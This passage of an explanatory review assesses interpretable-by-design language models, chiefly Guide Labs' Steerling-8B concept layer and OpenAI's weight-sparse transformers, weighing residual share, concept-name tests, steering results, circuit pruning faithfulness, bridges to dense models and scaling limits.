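The base model's score is about 11% below the average of the other six, which fits the company's claim of "within approximately 10%". But that average includes two weak models from 2023, and OLMo 2 leads by almost 16 points. The instruction-following version, which most people would use, is 26% below the average of its five rivals.

The models differ in training data, computation and architecture, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept layer. They do show that Steerling-8B is not a substitute for the better small models of 2024, let alone the strongest models of late 2026.

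### The size of the residual

After the second stage of training, the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to an average prediction, and the residual for 12.4%. After instruction tuning, the residual's share was 10.7%. Guide Labs calculates the concept share as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the insulin example, this is (2.8 + 0.8) / 4.1, or 88%, which is close to the real model's average. But the named concepts alone contribute 68%. The company's headline figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so users can't tell from it how much of a prediction has a readable explanation. After training, someone has to work out what the unnamed concepts mean, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

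Guide Labs reports in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that deleting the unreadable residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training a model without a residual was much more harmful. In an experiment with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a passage from 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. A model apparently needs the residual while it learns, even if it relies on it less later. Guide Labs kept the residual because of the drop in accuracy.

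The named and unnamed concepts can also overlap. The company's measure of dependence between them rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning, after falling in the previous stage. If an unnamed concept also carries information about diabetes, removing "diabetes care" removes only part of the information about diabetes that the model uses.

### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs had nine annotators test 100 of the named concepts. For each concept, it listed words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. The annotators saw only the words, suggested names, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 and judged 17% to be noisy or incoherent.

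Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The company's machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or 2.08 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

The study supports the names in the library, although it covers only 0.3% of them. It provides little evidence on whether the same names describe what happens inside Steerling-8B. To test this, Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each concept's name fits the words that the concept's direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

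Neither test would detect leakage. If the "diabetes care" direction also carried the patient's sex, its most favoured words might still all be about diabetes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries gender. The contribution of "sports" would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the name would describe only part of what was removed. None of the company's four main measures tests for this directly.

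Even perfect concept names would explain only the model's last step, because the concept layer comes after 32 layers of an ordinary transformer, the architecture most language models use. A user can see that the concept "diabetes care" favoured the word "insulin", but not how the model decided that the sentence was about diabetes. Guide Labs says that its guarantee covers specified questions and does not make the whole model understandable.

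The explanation based on training data is weaker still. Steerling-8B finds training passages that resemble its output, using a separate model's index and a learned translation between the two models. The release post says this shows which training data "drove the output", but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claims only that the passages are similar to it.

### Steering and the first outside test

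If concepts control the output, adding a concept's direction should make the model write about that concept. After the first stage of training, this failed for about a third of the concepts tested, which never became active no matter how strongly the researchers added their directions. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such additions during training. This fits its argument about validity, and also shows that building named concepts into a model was not enough to make them usable as controls.

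The second stage therefore included short periods of practice. Another model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. The combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version, so steering now worked about as well as ordinary prompting, but no better.

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable while other processes made its decisions. The objection isn't quite right about the model's last step, because deleting a concept's contribution there does change the scores. But leakage, overlap and the residual all allow a milder version of the problem, in which the named concepts are active but the important information is carried elsewhere.

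Basu and colleagues appear to have published the only outside test so far. In March 2026, they gave Steerling-8B the same medical cases as Qwen and changed the activity of 20 concepts associated with each kind of hazard. Before those changes, the model had missed 85 of the 132 urgent cases that physicians had written.

| Change | Missed cases corrected | Correct cases spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
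| Set hazard concepts to high values seen in correct cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Turning hazard concepts off also corrected nearly as many cases as turning them up. The two changes should have had opposite effects if the concepts controlled the diagnosis as their names suggest.

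The test is not decisive. The version Guide Labs released in February was a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also appear to have let it choose words partly at random, so some answers might have changed even without an edit. Diagnosing an emergency is also harder than writing about a chosen subject, and Guide Labs tested the easier task. Still, someone who notices the model has missed an emergency would want to correct it by editing the relevant concept, and that did not work here.

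Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced an invitation-only product built on the instruction-following model. The company has published the base model's weights and code, so other researchers can test for leakage or repeat the medical experiment under better conditions. The company's forecast that the same design would work for the most capable models is still extrapolated from a model with 8 billion parameters.

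## Weight-sparse transformers: training a model so that its circuits are small

Steerling-8B's named concepts explain only its last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted every layer by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The training doesn't specify which concepts the models use, but the models have so few connections that a person has a chance of working out afterwards what each connection does.

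### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is called a channel. In an ordinary (dense) model, a neuron connects to thousands of channels, so training can spread one concept over many of them.

The OpenAI models resemble GPT-2, an early language model, and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it kept one weight in four, it would keep only the 0.9 in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The model starts dense, and the fraction of weights kept shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Each neuron can then take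 input from only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept out.

### Finding a circuit and checking it

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

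To find the circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch and left the weights alone. An algorithm then adjusted the switches to minimise

(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

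A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every other node switched off, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's nodes are switched off. Sufficiency is the weaker evidence because the algorithm selected the nodes to be sufficient. Switching off the circuits also severely damaged performance, although the algorithm did not select the nodes for that effect.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

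In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first layer detects quotes. It produces a positive signal for an opening quote of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that layer classifies them. Its signal is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
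3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks back over the text. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then averages the tokens' "values", giving more weight to better matches. Here the key comes from the detector and the value from the classifier, while the query is nearly constant.
4. The head's output raises the probability of a closing double quote if it is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

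Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at three other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or 95%, of the head's attention. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.95 or −0.95.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. So the circuit explains what these parts do when a string closes, but they may do other things elsewhere. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

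A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

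### The price of small circuits

When the researchers pruned a sparse and a dense model with the same training loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits further but makes its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. This overhead is far larger than the one Guide Labs measured for its concept layer. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On one common processor, the hardware for multiplying dense blocks does about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues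 think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and do not expect them to match frontier models.

Small circuits also take effort to read. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In two of them, the parts had 100 or more connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace them without already knowing the task.

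### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained his own two-layer sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller. He then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Deciding which of thousands of nodes to switch off is a kind of training, so pruning can apparently create a behaviour as well as reveal one the model already had.

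In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right answer almost no probability in those cases.

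Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which made his circuits smaller. He suspects that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, would be more faithful, but doing so gave him circuits of about 100 nodes for "he" and "she". He presents all this as a criticism of the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

The bracket circuit holds up fairly well against this criticism, since it predicted a mistake that the unpruned model then made. The 16-fold figure is more vulnerable to it, because it comes from comparing circuit sizes without checking each circuit in this way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from another input instead of an average.

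### Bridges to an ordinary model

Nobody can deploy a model that costs hundreds of times too much, so the researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a finished dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" between the two at every layer. If h_d and h_s are the two models' activations at the same layer, each bridge consists of a map f from dense to sparse and a map g back again:

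f(h_d) ≈ h_s and g(h_s) ≈ h_d

Both maps are linear, except that f also sets all but the largest results to zero. The sparse model has to predict text, keep both maps accurate, and work in combination with the dense model. In the combined runs, one model computes the first few layers, a map converts the activations, and the other model computes the remaining layers. Training pushes the combined prediction towards the dense model's own.

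An investigator can then find a readable channel in the sparse model and edit its counterpart in the dense one. For the quote classifier, the edit is

change in h_d = s × (channel's value for a single quote − its value for a double quote) × (g's direction for that channel)

where s runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied this to a dense model reading a double-quoted string, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A second edit made the model treat "return True" more like "while True", which ends in a colon, but the effect was weaker.

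The dense model is left unchanged, so this is post-hoc explanation with the sparse model as a surrogate. This surrogate has to meet a stricter standard than those in the lending examples, because it must match the dense model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. The evidence is still limited to two edits, made through hand-picked channels in a dense model with only four layers. A successful edit shows that the dense model uses something like the quote classifier at that point, but the rest of its circuit could differ from the sparse model's. The combined runs also switched between models only once, although the researchers would ideally have trained on every mixture of layers.

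### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit covers one task, but in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to write a short rule, based on those places, for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

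They tested a rule by deleting the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75%, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

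| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it widens as the test gets stricter. Part of the gap may arise because deleting one weight from a dense model rarely has much effect, which leaves less for a rule to describe.

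Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros as trivially interpretable, so they can conclude that the great majority of the parameters have explanations. Since 99% of the weights are zero, that would be true even if none of the nonzero weights could be explained. Their rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of them only check for a particular token.

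### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in a model that somebody has already trained. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For an input h, the layer's output becomes

hW ≈ hAB = z₁B₁ + z₂B₂ + … + zₘBₘ

Here zᵢ is the activation of unit i. Column i of A determines which few inputs affect the unit, and row Bᵢ determines which few outputs the unit affects. An algorithm chooses A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² on a small sample of text, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Investigators can then rank the units, keep or remove some of them, and test for sufficiency and necessity as before.

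The method worked on one matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 Small up to Qwen3.5-27B. It needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods use to train their replacements, and its circuits had fewer connections at the same performance.

Replacing a whole model is harder because the errors add up. Yan and colleagues did this only for GPT-2 Small, replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices. The loss was 3.90 before they fine-tuned the nonzero entries and 3.44 after. A sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Removing the circuits found in that model barely hurt its performance on two of four tasks, while the decomposed GPT-2 passed this test on all four. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's method, because only about 68% of the sparse model's weights were zero, instead of 99% or more, and it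 had no limit on its activations.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train a finished model further so that each token draws on far fewer earlier tokens. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of its links between tokens, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

| Method | Special training | Use on a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | A new model from scratch | None without bridges |
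| Bridges | A new sparse model and the bridges | Explains the dense model without changing it |
| Sparse attention | Further training of the finished model | Explains the altered model |
| Sparse weight decomposition | None for one matrix, fine-tuning for a whole model | Explains a close approximation |
| Rules for single weights | None | Possible, but few rules hold up in dense models |

Ordinary models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of an ordinary model's neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features.

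Readable models can also be used to test post-hoc tools against a known answer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model in which only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer are active at a time. They checked how well two tools recovered the direction each neuron contributes. A sparse autoencoder's closest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's whole computation instead of only reproducing its output, reached 0.71.

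### Would this help with a frontier model?

How small models close quotation marks may tell us little about the strongest language models, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that even if the method scaled, circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous, and they accept that such behaviour might have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise offers "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

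They reply that a readable model doesn't have to be a frontier model to be useful. They would like to build a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, and look for patterns that recur at every size, so that investigators would know what to look for in a dense model. Alternatively, they could train a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception. Leo Gao, the lead author, similarly argues in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the special training a downside that his team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

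The reply depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The researchers found that both kinds have trouble with largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. The bracket mistake carried over as well. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. Bridges to a larger dense model would be a better test.

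Progress on scale has been slow. A year after the OpenAI paper, Barez and colleagues still call it challenging to keep a sparse model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from his models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding his team can devise. A critic who replied to his post thinks full understanding is impossible at any scale, because someone who explained one behaviour would still have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.
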